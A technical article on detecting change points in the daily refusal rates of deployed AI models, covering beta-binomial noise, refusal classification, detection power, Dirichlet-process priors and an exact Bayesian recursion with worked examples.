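The beta-binomial distribution has variance $n\mu(1-\mu)[1+(n-1)\rho]$, where $\rho = 1/(\phi+1)$. As $\rho$ approaches zero, it approaches the binomial distribution. In the medical example, $\rho$ is about 0.0021 and $\phi$ about 474. Under this model, two days typically differ by about 145 refusals, so a difference of 200 is unremarkable. The model is less convenient than the binomial because the segment totals no longer contain all the relevant information, and the auditor has to average over $\mu$ numerically.

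The auditor also needs a value for $\rho$, and a real change in the model can inflate the estimate. Over all 60 days of the running example, the daily counts have a variance of about 21, compared with about 12 for a binomial distribution with the overall rate of 6.5%. An auditor could mistake the change in the model for unstable traffic. *Multiscale Change-Point Inference* (2013) reports that dividing a real series into segments explained much of its apparent extra variation.

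Laney's chart avoids most of this by estimating the noise from differences between neighbouring days. In the running example, half the average squared difference is 12.4, close to the binomial figure, because the change affects only one of the 59 differences. The auditor can then use one value of $\rho$ for all regimes, much as *A computationally efficient, high-dimensional multiple changepoint procedure* (2020) does with a related distribution for counts.

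The beta-binomial model handles only temporary variation from day to day. If medical requests rise from 5% to 15% of traffic and stay there, the refusal rate enters a new regime even though the model has not changed. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, simulated more than 100,000 scenarios for monitoring heart surgery and found that changes in the mix of patients considerably affected the number of false alarms. For lasting changes, it is better to calculate the rate for each topic and combine the rates with fixed weights. With weights of 10% for medical requests and 90% for the rest, the combined rate in the example is 5% every day, whatever the mix of requests.

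### What counts as a refusal

A model can announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or promise an answer and leave out the important part. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore classify responses by what the model delivered, regardless of what it announced. A response is fully compliant if it delivers everything the user requested, partially compliant if it delivers a recognisable part, and non-compliant if it delivers none of it. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, which complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. Of the refusals the models put into words, 10% were implicit.

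Counting evasive answers as refusals can change the refusal rate substantially. When Dai and colleagues reran the "Abortion" page 100 times, GPT-4.1 openly refused 88 times and avoided the task in the other 12 responses, so its refusal rate is either 88% or 100%. The auditor should keep separate daily counts of full refusals, partial or evasive answers, and full answers. If an update replaces refusals with partial answers, the refusal count falls as the partial-answer count rises.

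Written rules help classify the hard cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and a request for clarification as ambiguous. Errors need a separate rule, such as counting answers that don't match a known answer or code that doesn't run. The auditor should always divide the error count by the total number of probes, because a rise in refusals leaves fewer answers that could be wrong.

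Matching responses against a list of refusal phrases takes little compute, but the lists go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and that by early 2026 this had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A list that relied on "I'm sorry" would have shown a collapse in refusals that never happened. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5.

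Even a fixed judge makes mistakes, and they hide part of any real shift. If the judge catches a share $s$ of true refusals and wrongly flags a share $f$ of other responses, a true rate $r$ appears as

$$q = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked two judges against human labels on 200 responses. A phrase list caught 53 of 94 refusals and wrongly flagged 4 of the 106 other responses. A trained classifier caught 87 refusals but wrongly flagged 13 other responses. With these error rates, if the true refusal rate rose from 5% to 8%, the measured rate would rise from 6.4% to 8.0% with the phrase list and from 16.3% to 18.7% with the classifier. Under binomial noise, either judge would need almost four times as many probes as a perfect one to detect the change. The classifier is far more accurate overall, but its false positives cancel that advantage when true refusals are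 rare.

A change of judge is worse, because it can create a change point. Larsen had two language models label the same 35,005 responses. The first labelled 87.0% as refusals and the second 80.4%, so an auditor who switched from the first to the second would record a drop of 6.6 percentage points. If auditors store every raw response, they can relabel the whole series with one judge. They can also use a small set of human-labelled items to check whether a judge has changed.

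### How small a shift the counts can show

Suppose that there are $N$ probes on each side of a possible change, and that the rate rises from $r$ to $r+\delta$. A reasonable requirement is that the rise should be four times its standard error:

$$\delta = 4\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)+(r+\delta)(1-r-\delta)}{N}}$$

A rise of this size has about an 84% chance of producing an estimate more than three standard errors above zero. If nothing has changed, a difference that large in either direction occurs about once in 370 comparisons. This threshold is fairly strict because the auditor usually has to check many possible dates.

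The table gives the smallest detectable rise, in percentage points, at three base rates, assuming 200 probes a day. All three base rates are realistic, since Dai and colleagues measured refusal rates of 0.4% for GPT-5, 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 30.9% for DeepSeek on pages about topics that are sensitive in China.

| Days on each side | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 19.2 |
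| 7 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

The figures for a single day at 0.5% are rough, because the auditor expects only one refusal. At low base rates, the auditor can detect smaller shifts in percentage points, but the shifts must be larger relative to the base rate. With a month of data on each side of the change, a rate of 0.5% must more than double for the auditor to detect the rise, while a rise from 30% to 33.4% is detectable. Detecting the running example's rise from 5% to 8% takes 11 days of data on each side. Detecting the same proportional rise takes 115 days from a base of 0.5% and little more than one day from a base of 30%.

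These calculations assume binomial noise. With the fixed list described earlier, detecting the rise to 8% would take less than three days if six prompts went from never refused to always refused. Detection can be much harder with live traffic. If changes in the mix of users move the daily rate up and down by one percentage point, 30 days of data on each side of the shift can't reveal a rise of less than about one point, even with millions of requests a day. Detecting a smaller rise would require more days of data.

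The length of a counting period matters less than the total number of probes, but it limits how precisely the auditor can date a change. Weekly totals contain the same number of refusals as daily ones, but a midweek change gives that week an intermediate rate. Short regimes can disappear. Four days at 8% in a fortnight otherwise at 5% raise the fortnight's average only to 5.9%. Slow collection has the same effect. Each of Dai and colleagues' rounds took about ten days, and they dated every response by the day its batch finished, so a change during a round would have been hard to date.

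### Separate series for separate topics

A pooled rate can stay level while a model's behaviour changes. Suppose half of the 200 probes concern medicine and half concern politics. An update lowers the refusal rate on medicine from 8% to 2% and raises it on politics from 2% to 8%. The total stays at 10 refusals a day, but either series on its own would meet the requirement above in just over four days.

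Splitting the counts by topic also helps when only one topic changes. With ten topics of 20 probes each, a rise from 5% to 25% in one topic lifts the pooled rate only to 7%. An auditor needs 23 days of data on each side of the change to detect it in the pooled series, but only five in the topic's own series. If the change affects all topics equally, the pooled series is far better. With a month of data on each side, an auditor can detect a rise as small as 1.7 points from a base of 5% in the pooled series, while a rise in a single topic's series must be at least 6.3 points. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep both.

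More series also mean more false findings. With 421 topics, as in AI Watchman, one comparison per topic would produce about one apparent shift by chance, even with a threshold of three standard errors. Choosing a few broad topics before looking at the data limits the number of false findings.

### Repeated prompts, gaps and changes to the list

Sending a prompt several times a day measures its refusal probability more precisely. For detecting a change on a given list, ten responses to each of 20 prompts are about as good as one response to each of 200 similar prompts, but they cover fewer subjects. Repeats help most on borderline prompts and are wasted on prompts that always get the same response. Cost is another reason to repeat only some prompts. One round of single responses from GPT-5 cost Dai and colleagues between $150 and $210, and they estimate that repeating the queries to measure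 variation could multiply that cost by 100.

The auditor should keep all the repeated responses rather than reduce them to a majority vote. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, and more at high temperatures, to find the label that a model gives most often. That suits a safety test, but monitoring requires the counts, because a prompt's most common label stays the same when its refusal probability rises from 10% to 40%.

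The temperature should stay fixed as well. Setting it to zero makes responses more consistent but not always identical. In Larsen's tests at that setting, one model gave the same text five times for 73% of prompts and another for 18%. Each probe should also start a new conversation, because earlier messages can influence the response.

Missing days are easy to handle in the likelihood. A day without data has $n_t=0$ and contributes a factor of 1, and a day with 80 completed probes has $n_t=80$. This works only if the missing probes are a random selection. If the prompts always run in the same order, runs that stop early lose the same prompts each time, which can create an apparent jump like the one in DeepSeek's incomplete run. Shuffling the prompts every day prevents this. If the rate changes during a gap, the counts do not identify the day it changed.

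Some failed requests are refusals. GPT-5 and DeepSeek sometimes return an error code when a safety filter blocks a prompt. A script that treats every failed request as missing data would discard these refusals, and the recorded refusal rate would fall if a provider switched from written refusals to error codes. The auditor should count safety blocks as refusals and exclude only outages.

Changes to the list can create change points even when the model's behavior stays the same. Replacing two prompts that the model always refuses with two that it always answers lowers the rate from 5% to 4%. Small changes in procedure can also affect the counts. In their first run with GPT-4.1, Dai and colleagues found that 103 of 166 refusals cited the length of the text. From August 15, 2025, they shortened such texts to 19,000 characters and tried again, which removed some of the refusals. Counts from before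 and after that date therefore measure slightly different things.

An auditor who has to replace prompts should run the old and new lists side by side for a few weeks. Counts from the prompts common to both lists can continue the old series, while counts from the new prompts start a separate one.

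## Choosing the model and the prior on the number of regimes

To infer from daily refusal counts which days share a rate, the auditor needs a model of which kinds of change are possible, such as a return to an earlier rate, and a prior on how many changes to expect. Several models use a Dirichlet process to do this, and they suit different kinds of change.

Using a Dirichlet process as the prior for the distribution of the observations can produce strong evidence for a change that did not happen. Petrone and Raftery (1997), in *A note on the Dirichlet process prior in Bayesian nonparametric inference*, used it this way for the observations before and after a single possible change. They simulated 20 values with no change. A conventional model with normal distributions gave a Bayes factor of 7.3 in favour of no change, but the Dirichlet-process version gave one of about 5,000 in favour of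 a change. The process makes repeated values likely, so 20 distinct values are improbable under it, but less so if the data are split into two groups of similar size. This problem does not apply directly to refusal counts, because a response is either a refusal or not, and the binomial or beta-binomial distribution already describes the counts. The models below use the process for the rates or for the lengths of the regimes.

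### Four ways to use the process

The simplest model is a plain mixture, in which every day draws its own rate from a shared random distribution:

$$y_t \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n_t,\theta_t), \qquad \theta_t \sim G, \qquad G \sim \mathrm{DP}(\beta, H)$$

Because $G$ is discrete, many days share the same rate. Kozumi and Hasegawa proposed a change-point model of this kind in 2000, but Mastrantonio objects that the model ignores the order of the observations. In the running example, 13 refusals are about 1.1 times as probable at a rate of 8% as at 5%. The mixture would therefore give the two rates nearly equal probability for a day with 13 refusals, whether it was day 10, surrounded by days at the lower rate, or day 50. A mixture makes sense if a provider sends each day's probes to one of two groups of servers more or less at random.

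Left-to-right models, in which a regime never comes back once it has ended, do use the order. If the current regime has lasted $r$ days, the version by Ko and colleagues gives these probabilities for the next day:

$$P(\text{stay}) = \frac{r-1+\alpha}{r-1+\alpha+\beta}, \qquad P(\text{new regime}) = \frac{\beta}{r-1+\alpha+\beta}$$

$\alpha$ adds weight to staying in the current regime. Without it, every new regime would end after one day, because it would have no record of staying yet. Mastrantonio's version has $\alpha=1$. Each new regime draws a fresh rate from $H$, so two regimes never have exactly the same rate. This suits a sequence of updates that each give the AI model a new rate.

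It wastes information after a rollback. Suppose again that the rate is 5% for 20 days, 8% for 20 days and 5% for the last 20. A left-to-right model estimates three rates, and each estimate uses only 20 days of data. In a shared-level model, separate regimes can have the same rate. Ahrabian, Enshaeifar and colleagues (2017), in *Segment Parameter Labelling in MCMC Mean-Shift Change Detection*, built one by applying the Dirichlet process to whole segments instead of single observations. The rate of regime $j$ then follows the restaurant rule, with earlier regimes as the customers:

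$$\theta^*_j \mid \theta^*_1,\dots,\theta^*_{j-1} \;\sim\; \frac{1}{j-1+\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{j-1}\delta_{\theta^*_i} \;+\; \frac{\beta}{j-1+\beta}\,H$$

Here $\delta_{\theta}$ puts all its probability on the value $\theta$, and $\beta$ controls how often a new rate appears. A separate prior governs where the change points fall. With $\beta=1$, the third regime has a one-in-three chance of taking each of the two earlier rates and a one-in-three chance of taking a new one. Repeating the second regime's rate would mean no change, so an auditor may prefer to exclude it. The third regime is then equally likely to return to the first rate, as in a rollback, or to take a new one.

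With average counts and a flat prior, the data in this example favour a shared rate for the outer regimes over two separate rates by about 82 to one. With a shared rate, the model estimates the 5% rate from 40 days instead of 20. In simulations with repeating levels, Ahrabian and colleagues' method found far more of the true changes than a similar Bayesian method with a separate level for every segment. A non-Bayesian method found even more.

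A hidden Markov model goes further and also learns which rate tends to follow which. It treats each rate as a state and gives each state its own probabilities for the next day. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, developed a version with no limit on the number of states, to work out who is speaking when in recordings of meetings. They chose it over a change-point model because people in a meeting usually speak more than once. The model has two layers:

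$$\omega \sim \mathrm{GEM}(\gamma), \qquad \pi_j \sim \mathrm{DP}\!\left(\alpha+\kappa,\; \frac{\alpha\,\omega+\kappa\,\delta_j}{\alpha+\kappa}\right)$$

The weights $\omega$ follow GEM($\gamma$), the stick-breaking distribution with concentration $\gamma$, and determine how common each state is overall. The row $\pi_j$ holds the probabilities of moving from state $j$ to every state. All the rows share $\omega$, so different states can lead to the same next state. The parameter $\kappa$ raises the probability of staying in state $j$, which averages $(\alpha\omega_j+\kappa)/(\alpha+\kappa)$. With $\alpha=1$, $\kappa=29$ and $\omega_j=0.5$, this average is 98.3% a day.

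Fox and colleagues found that without $\kappa$, the model creates redundant states and switches rapidly between them. Applied to refusals, it could fit random variation by alternating between spurious rates of 4% and 6%. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) still uses the sticky version to keep estimated emotional states from changing too often. But the sticky version has many transition probabilities to estimate, and a 60-day series with two changes contains only two transitions between different rates. For a single rollback, the shared-level model offers the same benefit with less to estimate.

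| Model | What the Dirichlet process governs | Kind of change it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | The rate of each day | Irregular switching from day to day |
| Left-to-right | The length of each regime | Updates that each bring a new rate |
| Shared-level | The rate of each regime | Rollbacks and other exact returns |
| Sticky hidden Markov | The moves between rates | Repeated alternation among a few rates |

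All four can only approximate a steady climb, by dividing it into steps.

### What the process adds to Chib's model

The left-to-right rule looks new, but it gives the same probabilities as the model in Chib's *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (1998). In that model, regime $i$ continues each day with an unknown probability $p_i$, which has a Beta($a,b$) prior. Suppose the regime has lasted $r$ days, so it has already continued $r-1$ times. By the same updating rule as for refusals, $p_i$ now has a Beta($a+r-1,\,b$) distribution. Averaging over it gives

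$$P(\text{stay}) = \frac{r-1+a}{r-1+a+b}$$

With $a=\alpha$ and $b=\beta$, this is Ko and colleagues' rule, as they point out themselves.

Mastrantonio gets the same result through stick-breaking. The fraction $\pi_k$ that the construction breaks off the remaining stick becomes the probability that regime $k$ continues for another day. These fractions have a Beta($1,\beta$) distribution, so this is Chib's model with $a=1$, $b=\beta$ and no last regime.

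The only real difference between the Dirichlet-process model and Chib's model is that the Dirichlet-process model has no last regime. Chib's model has a fixed number of regimes, and the last one cannot end. The Dirichlet process puts no limit on the number of regimes, so the auditor does not have to choose a maximum. But a 60-day series can have at most 60 regimes, so Chib's model with 60 regimes would give exactly the same prior over the possible divisions of the series, provided it was not required to use all 60.

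A lower maximum can distort the results. Pedroso, Loschi and Quintana (2021), in *Multipartition model for multiple change point identification*, found that a recent extension of Chib's model gave very different answers for different maximums. Requiring an exact number of changes is worse, as Koop and Potter (2004) show in *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models*. One seemingly neutral prior for two changes makes the first equally likely on any day and the second equally likely on any later day. In a 60-day series, this prior gives the second change an 8.0% chance of coming immediately after day 59, the last possible position, and a 1.2% chance of coming immediately after day 30. An auditor who used it could mistake the effect of the prior for evidence of a recent change.

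### How long regimes last

The hazard is the probability that the current regime ends in the next period, given how long it has lasted. In Mastrantonio's version, the Beta($1,\beta$) prior for the probability of continuing becomes Beta($r,\beta$) after $r$ days. Its mean is $r/(r+\beta)$, so the hazard is

$$h(r) = \frac{\beta}{r+\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.2$, it falls from 17% after one day to 0.7% after thirty. To last longer than $d$ days, a regime has to survive the hazard $d$ times:

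$$P(D>d) = \prod_{r=1}^{d}\frac{r}{r+\beta} = \frac{\Gamma(d+1)\,\Gamma(1+\beta)}{\Gamma(d+1+\beta)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Multiplying the probability of surviving $d-1$ times by the hazard on day $d$ gives the distribution of lengths:

$$P(D=d) = \beta\,B(d,\,\beta+1)$$

For large $d$, the probability that a regime lasts longer than $d$ days shrinks roughly like $d^{-\beta}$. The mean length is the sum of these probabilities over all $d$ from zero upward, which is $\beta/(\beta-1)$ if $\beta$ is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. Many regimes can be short even when the mean is infinite. With $\beta=0.2$, one regime in six ends after a single day and half end within three weeks, but 28% last more than a year.

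Each regime has a constant but unknown chance of ending, and a regime that has lasted a month probably has a low one, so the hazard can fall without providers losing interest in updating their models. It is more questionable to treat each regime's chance of ending as unrelated to the others. After a change, the model discards everything the auditor has learned about how often this provider makes updates, and the hazard jumps back to 17%. The model therefore tends to follow a real change with one or two very short regimes.

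A similar problem affects the start of the series. The change-point model treats the first day of monitoring as the first day of a regime, although the deployed model may have been stable for months. With $\beta=0.2$, the prior makes a single change in 60 days 47 times as likely to come right after day 1 as right after day 30.

Ko and colleagues' extra parameter can keep the hazard nearly constant. With $\alpha=290$ and $\beta=10$, the hazard falls only from 3.3% after one day to 3.0% after thirty, and the mean regime length is 33 days. Large values of both parameters suit an auditor who already has a good idea of how often changes occur.

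There are too few records of real changes to tell which shape is right. The three overlapping changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 produced regimes of 22, 12, 3, 6 and 4 days. The best constant hazard, about 11% a day, makes these lengths roughly 25 times as probable as the best value of $\beta$ in Mastrantonio's model does, mainly because no regime lasted only one day. But this comparison leaves out the quieter periods before and after. If the service had also been stable for 60 days both before and after these regimes, the ratio would fall to about 5.

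### Schedules and release dates

If a provider updates its model once a month, the hazard should be close to zero just after an update and rise as the next one approaches, so a falling hazard is plainly wrong. *Estimation and forecasting in models with multiple breaks* (Koop and Potter, 2007) uses a Poisson distribution for regime lengths, which gives a hazard that rises in this way. With a mean of 30 days, the hazard is about 1.4% on day 20 and 14% on day 30.

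In the running example, using the wrong shape does little harm. A hazard of 0.7% where 14% would be right lowers the prior log-odds of a real change by about 3 nats. If both rates are known, a day at 8% provides on average about 1.6 nats of evidence against a rate of 5%, so two more days of data make up for the error. The error matters more when the shift is small or soon reversed.

An auditor who knows the release dates can use them in the prior. Climate researchers have a similar problem with temperature records, where moving a weather station or replacing a gauge can cause a jump. In *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times*, Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi (2015) give each month an independent probability of being a change point, with a higher probability for months when the station's log records such an event. They find that using the logs can improve the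 detection of shifts and the accuracy of the estimated dates.

An auditor could give the date of an announced release a 30% chance of being a change point and every other day a 1% chance. Suppose a week of average counts on each side of a date gives a Bayes factor of 4.2 in favor of a change. The probability of a change then rises from 30% to 64% for the release date, but only from 1% to 4% for an ordinary date.

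Weather station logs are often incomplete, and many of the events they record have no effect on the temperature. Release notes have the same faults. The announced release of Claude Opus 4.6 left refusals on the biology prompts almost unchanged, and an auditor may be most interested in changes that nobody announced. The prior probability of a shift should therefore be above zero on ordinary days and well below 100% on release days.

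The release-date prior can also make the analysis assign an unannounced change to the wrong date. Suppose the refusal rate rises to 8% two days before a release. Those two days provide about 3.2 nats of evidence for the true date, but the prior favours the release date by 3.7 nats. The analysis would slightly favour the release date, and the auditor might blame the wrong event. The auditor should repeat the analysis with equal prior probabilities for all days to see whether the date moves. The auditor should also set the prior probabilities before looking at the counts, and not raise them for dates that stand out only because the counts jumped.

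### How many regimes to expect

The concentration parameter strongly affects the prior expected number of regimes in a left-to-right model. The table shows this effect for a 60-day series under Mastrantonio's version.

| $\beta$ | Hazard after 1 day | Hazard after 30 days | Chance of no change | Expected regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 0.2% | 79% | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.7% | 41% | 2.3 |
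| 0.5 | 33% | 1.6% | 11% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 15 |

In the original restaurant rule, $\beta=1$ gives only 4.7 groups in 60 days, because the chance of a new group keeps falling as the whole series grows. Here that chance jumps back up with every new regime, so an auditor cannot reuse a value of $\beta$ from one kind of model in another.

Mastrantonio gives $\beta$ a half-normal prior, the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, instead of fixing it. For simulated series of 1,500 observations with seven true regimes, the prior's variance parameter was 1,000 (a median $\beta$ of about 21), and 90% of the prior probability fell between 741 and 1,477 regimes. For 112 years of British coal-mining disasters, the variance parameter was 0.1 (a median $\beta$ of about 0.21), and 90% of the prior probability fell between 1 and 10 regimes.

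The extreme setting did little harm in the simulations because the data were so informative. In one simulated series, the 95% range for $\beta$ was 0.08 to 0.37. But the coal-mining series is much shorter, and the number of regimes remained very uncertain even with the tighter prior. Sixty daily refusal counts are more like the coal-mining series, so the tighter prior is the better starting point. Ko and colleagues give both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vague Gamma priors with a mean of 1. In their main simulation, they instead fixed $\alpha$ at 3 and $\beta$ at 2, which implies an average regime of only four periods.

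Since the meaning of $\beta$ is hard to guess, the auditor should simulate series from the prior and count the regimes in each before fitting the model, as Mastrantonio did. If the typical simulated series has 15 regimes in two months, the prior is wrong for most deployed models.

Other priors state the expected number of changes more directly. A product partition model gives each possible division of the series a probability proportional to a product with one factor for each segment:

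$$P(S_1,\dots,S_k) \propto \prod_{j=1}^{k} c(S_j)$$

The factor $c(S_j)$, called a cohesion, measures how strongly the days in a segment belong together before anyone has seen the data. Left-to-right models also have this form, with the factor $\beta B(n_j,\beta+1)$ for a completed regime of $n_j$ days. The most common choice gives every day the same probability $p$ of starting a new regime, so a division of $n$ days into $k$ regimes has probability $p^{k-1}(1-p)^{n-k}$. All regimes share one $p$, so the auditor can use each change to update how soon to expect the next. With a Beta(1, 59) prior for $p$, a 60-day series has a 50% chance of no change, 25% of one change and 13% of two.

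Martínez and Mena (2014), in *On a Nonparametric Change Point Detection Model in Markovian Regimes*, start from the restaurant rule and make it respect time. They take the total probability that the rule gives to groups of certain sizes and assign it to divisions of the series into consecutive blocks of those sizes. For a Dirichlet process, the result is

$$P(n_1,\dots,n_k) = \frac{n!}{k!}\;\frac{\beta^{k}}{\beta(\beta+1)\cdots(\beta+n-1)}\;\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_j}$$

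This keeps the restaurant rule's distribution for the number of groups. It also treats early and late changes alike, but favours blocks of very unequal length, because the product of the $1/n_j$ is smallest when the blocks are equal. Petrone and Raftery noticed that the Dirichlet process also favours unequal groups when it is a prior for parameters instead of data.

| Prior for 60 days | Chance of no change | Expected regimes | One change: day 1 against day 30 | One change: day 59 against day 30 |
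|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, $\beta=0.2$ | 41% | 2.3 | 47 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |
| Ordered partition, $\beta=0.2$ | 41% | 1.9 | 15 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| Common probability, Beta(1, 59) | 50% | 2.0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Martínez and Mena's full model has a second parameter, $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 gives the Dirichlet process. Larger values make the result less dependent on the number of changes expected under the prior. They tested this on 15 simulated observations with one true change. When the prior mean was 11 changes, the most probable number under the posterior was eight with $\sigma=0$ and one with $\sigma=0.9$. But when the prior mean was one change, the correct number, the posterior probability of the true division was 70% with $\sigma=0$, while with $\sigma=0.9$ the model gave 82% probability to no change. A large $\sigma$ is therefore useful only to an auditor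 who has little idea how many changes to expect.

For the full running example, the choice among these priors hardly matters. The prior odds against a single change after day 30, compared with no change, are 117 to one under the common-probability prior, 150 to one under the ordered partition and about 280 to one under the left-to-right prior, but the average counts favour the change by 59 million to one. The choice matters more with only 14 days on each side, when the data favour the change by 560 to one. The posterior odds for a change on that date are then about 5 to one under the left-to-right prior with $\beta=0.2$, and less than 2 to one with $\beta=0.05$.

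The common-probability prior is the easiest to explain and gives every date the same probability of a shift, which makes it a good default for a single series. But the auditor has to use the same $p$ for quiet months and for clusters of short regimes, such as a faulty update followed by a quick fix. A left-to-right model with a small $\beta$ handles such clusters better.

### The prior for the rates

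The model draws each new regime's rate from the base distribution $H$, so the choice of $H$ also affects the number of regimes. The Beta(1, 19) prior, for example, puts 95% of its probability below 14.6%. Its density is about 7.5 at a rate of 5% and 4.2 at 8%, compared with 1 everywhere for the flat prior. The penalty for each additional regime with a rate in this range is therefore 1.4 to 2 nats smaller than under the flat prior.

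Such a prior would not hide a jump to a very high refusal rate. If the rate rose from 5% to 77%, the prior's low density at 77% would reduce the support for the new regime by about 23 nats, but a single day of 200 probes would provide more than 350 nats of evidence for it. The prior would, however, pull the first day's estimate down to about 70% until more data arrived.

In a shared-level model, the prior for the rates affects the evidence for a rollback. A new rate requires a new draw from $H$ but a return to an old rate does not, so a very wide $H$ makes exact returns look more convincing than they should. In the rollback example, the evidence for a shared rate drops from 82:1 to about 11:1 if Beta(1, 19) replaces the flat prior. An auditor who reports that a provider has restored the old behaviour should give the result under both priors.

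The base distribution should come from earlier measurements of the same kind of prompt, or from similar models. For a model that refuses about 0.5% of prompts, Beta(1, 199) is a reasonable counterpart to Beta(1, 19). Basing the prior on the average of the series under study uses the same data twice, although the effect is small if the prior stays wide. Ko and colleagues instead estimate the centre and spread of the regime means along with the other parameters, but one or two changes provide little information about that spread.

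All of these priors treat the rates before and after an update as independent, although they are related. A more realistic prior would centre each new rate on the previous one, so that a move from 5% to 8% would be more likely than one from 5% to 12%. Pedroso and colleagues cite two models that link neighbouring regimes in this way. However, the probability of a segment's counts then depends on the segments next to it, so the simple formula for the marginal likelihood no longer applies. With months of data, independent rates and a sensible $H$ are usually good enough.

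### Several series at once

An auditor who tracks refusals, errors and several topics has to decide whether these series share change points. Sharing them makes it easier to detect an update that affects every series, but it does not identify which series changed. Pedroso and colleagues solve this problem by dividing the timeline independently for each parameter. With independent divisions, however, a clear jump in refusals on day 30 does not raise the probability of a change in errors on the same day, although one update could easily cause both.

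*Using Joint Random Partition Models for Flexible Change Point Analysis* (2022) gives each series its own change points but correlates the probabilities of a change on a given day across series. A change in one series then makes a change in another more likely on that day, without requiring it. This suits topic-level refusal rates well, since an update may affect refusals on medicine and politics together or on only one of them. With only one or two updates on record, the auditor has to choose the strength of the correlation mostly by judgement.

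## Computing the posterior

The posterior gives a probability to every possible division of the series into regimes. Ko and colleagues, Mastrantonio, and Martínez and Mena approximate it by random sampling. *Bayesian Changepoint Analysis* (2020) argues that only exact methods leave no doubt about accuracy, but that they work only for restricted models. The left-to-right model with a fixed $\beta$ is restricted enough that an auditor can calculate the posterior for refusal counts exactly in a fraction of a second.

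### An exact recursion

In a left-to-right model, the hazard depends only on how long the current regime has lasted, and every regime draws its rate independently. Once a new regime begins, the earlier counts don't help predict the later ones, so the only unknown the auditor needs to track is the age of the current regime. Adams and MacKay built their method on this idea.

Let $w_t(r)$ be the joint probability of the counts up to day $t$ and of the current regime being $r$ days old. If those $r$ days contain $Y_r$ refusals in $N_r$ probes, the next day's count has probability

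$$p(y \mid Y_r,N_r)=\binom{n}{y}\frac{B(a+Y_r+y,\;b+N_r-Y_r+n-y)}{B(a+Y_r,\;b+N_r-Y_r)}$$

On day 1, $w_1(1)=p(y_1\mid 0,0)$. Every later day takes two updates, one for a regime that continues and one for a regime that has just begun:

$$w_{t+1}(r+1)=w_t(r)\,[1-h(r)]\;p(y_{t+1}\mid Y_r,N_r)$$

$$w_{t+1}(1)=p(y_{t+1}\mid 0,0)\sum_r w_t(r)\,h(r)$$

Here $h(r)=\beta/(r+\beta)$ is the hazard. Dividing the weights for a day by their sum gives the posterior for the regime's age on that day.

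Suppose an auditor sends 10 probes a day and gets 0, 1, 6 and 5 refusals. With $\beta=0.2$, the hazard is 1/6 after one day, 1/11 after two and 1/16 after three. With a flat prior, a new regime gives each of the 11 possible counts a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%.

| Day | Refusals | Regime 1 day old | 2 days old | 3 days old | 4 days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 6.5% | 93.5% | – | – |
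| 3 | 6 | 81.7% | 7.2% | 11.1% | – |
| 4 | 5 | 9.5% | 78.4% | 7.0% | 5.1% |

On day 2, one refusal has a probability of 26.2% if the first regime continues. Multiplying by the 5/6 chance of continuing gives 0.218, against 0.015 for a new regime, so the first regime has probably continued. On day 3, six refusals have a probability of only 0.14% under a regime that began on day 1, and the count raises the probability of a new regime from 9.6% to 81.7%. On day 4, most of this probability moves one column to the right, because the regime that began on day 3 is now two days old. Four days can be divided into regimes in only eight ways, and summing over all eight gives the same figures, so an auditor can use the table to test code.

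Adams and MacKay's pseudocode defines run length differently. There, a run length of zero means that the regime ended with today's observation and that tomorrow's will start a new one. With a constant hazard, the probability of a run length of zero equals the hazard whatever the counts, so it can't be used to detect a change.

### Dating the earlier changes

The last row of the table gives a 78.4% probability that the most recent change came right after day 2. The probability of *any* change after day 2 is higher, 87.1%, because there could have been another one after day 3.

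To date all the changes, the auditor also needs a recursion that runs backwards. *Simulation-based Bayesian analysis for multiple changepoints* sets out a version due to Fearnhead. Let $R(s)$ be the probability of all the counts from day $s$ to the last day $T$, given that a regime begins on day $s$, and let $m(s,u)$ be the marginal likelihood of days $s$ to $u$ as one segment. Then

$$R(s)=\sum_{d=1}^{T-s}P(D=d)\,m(s,s+d-1)\,R(s+d)\;+\;P(D>T-s)\,m(s,T)$$

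The sum covers regimes that end before the series does, and the last term covers a regime that is still running on the last day. The probability of a change right after day $s$ is

$$P(\text{change after } s\mid y_1,\dots,y_T)=\frac{R(s+1)\sum_r w_s(r)\,h(r)}{\sum_r w_T(r)}$$

The auditor can also draw whole divisions at random from the posterior. They start on the last day and draw an age from that day's row of the table. If the age is two days, the last regime began on day 3 and the one before it ended on day 2. The auditor then takes the row for day 2, multiplies each probability by the hazard at that age to account for the regime ending there, and draws again. In the example, this gives an 88.7% chance that the earlier regime covered both of the first two days. With a constant hazard the multiplication makes no difference, so code written for that case may leave it out and give wrong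 answers when the hazard changes with age.

The draws are independent, which *Efficient Bayesian analysis of multiple changepoint models with dependence across segments* (2009) lists as an advantage over samplers that move step by step. Counting the regimes in each draw gives the posterior distribution of the number of regimes. Mastrantonio found no way to draw a whole division at once and updates it piece by piece, but this procedure can draw the whole division for counts with a Beta prior.

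### Cost and starting conditions

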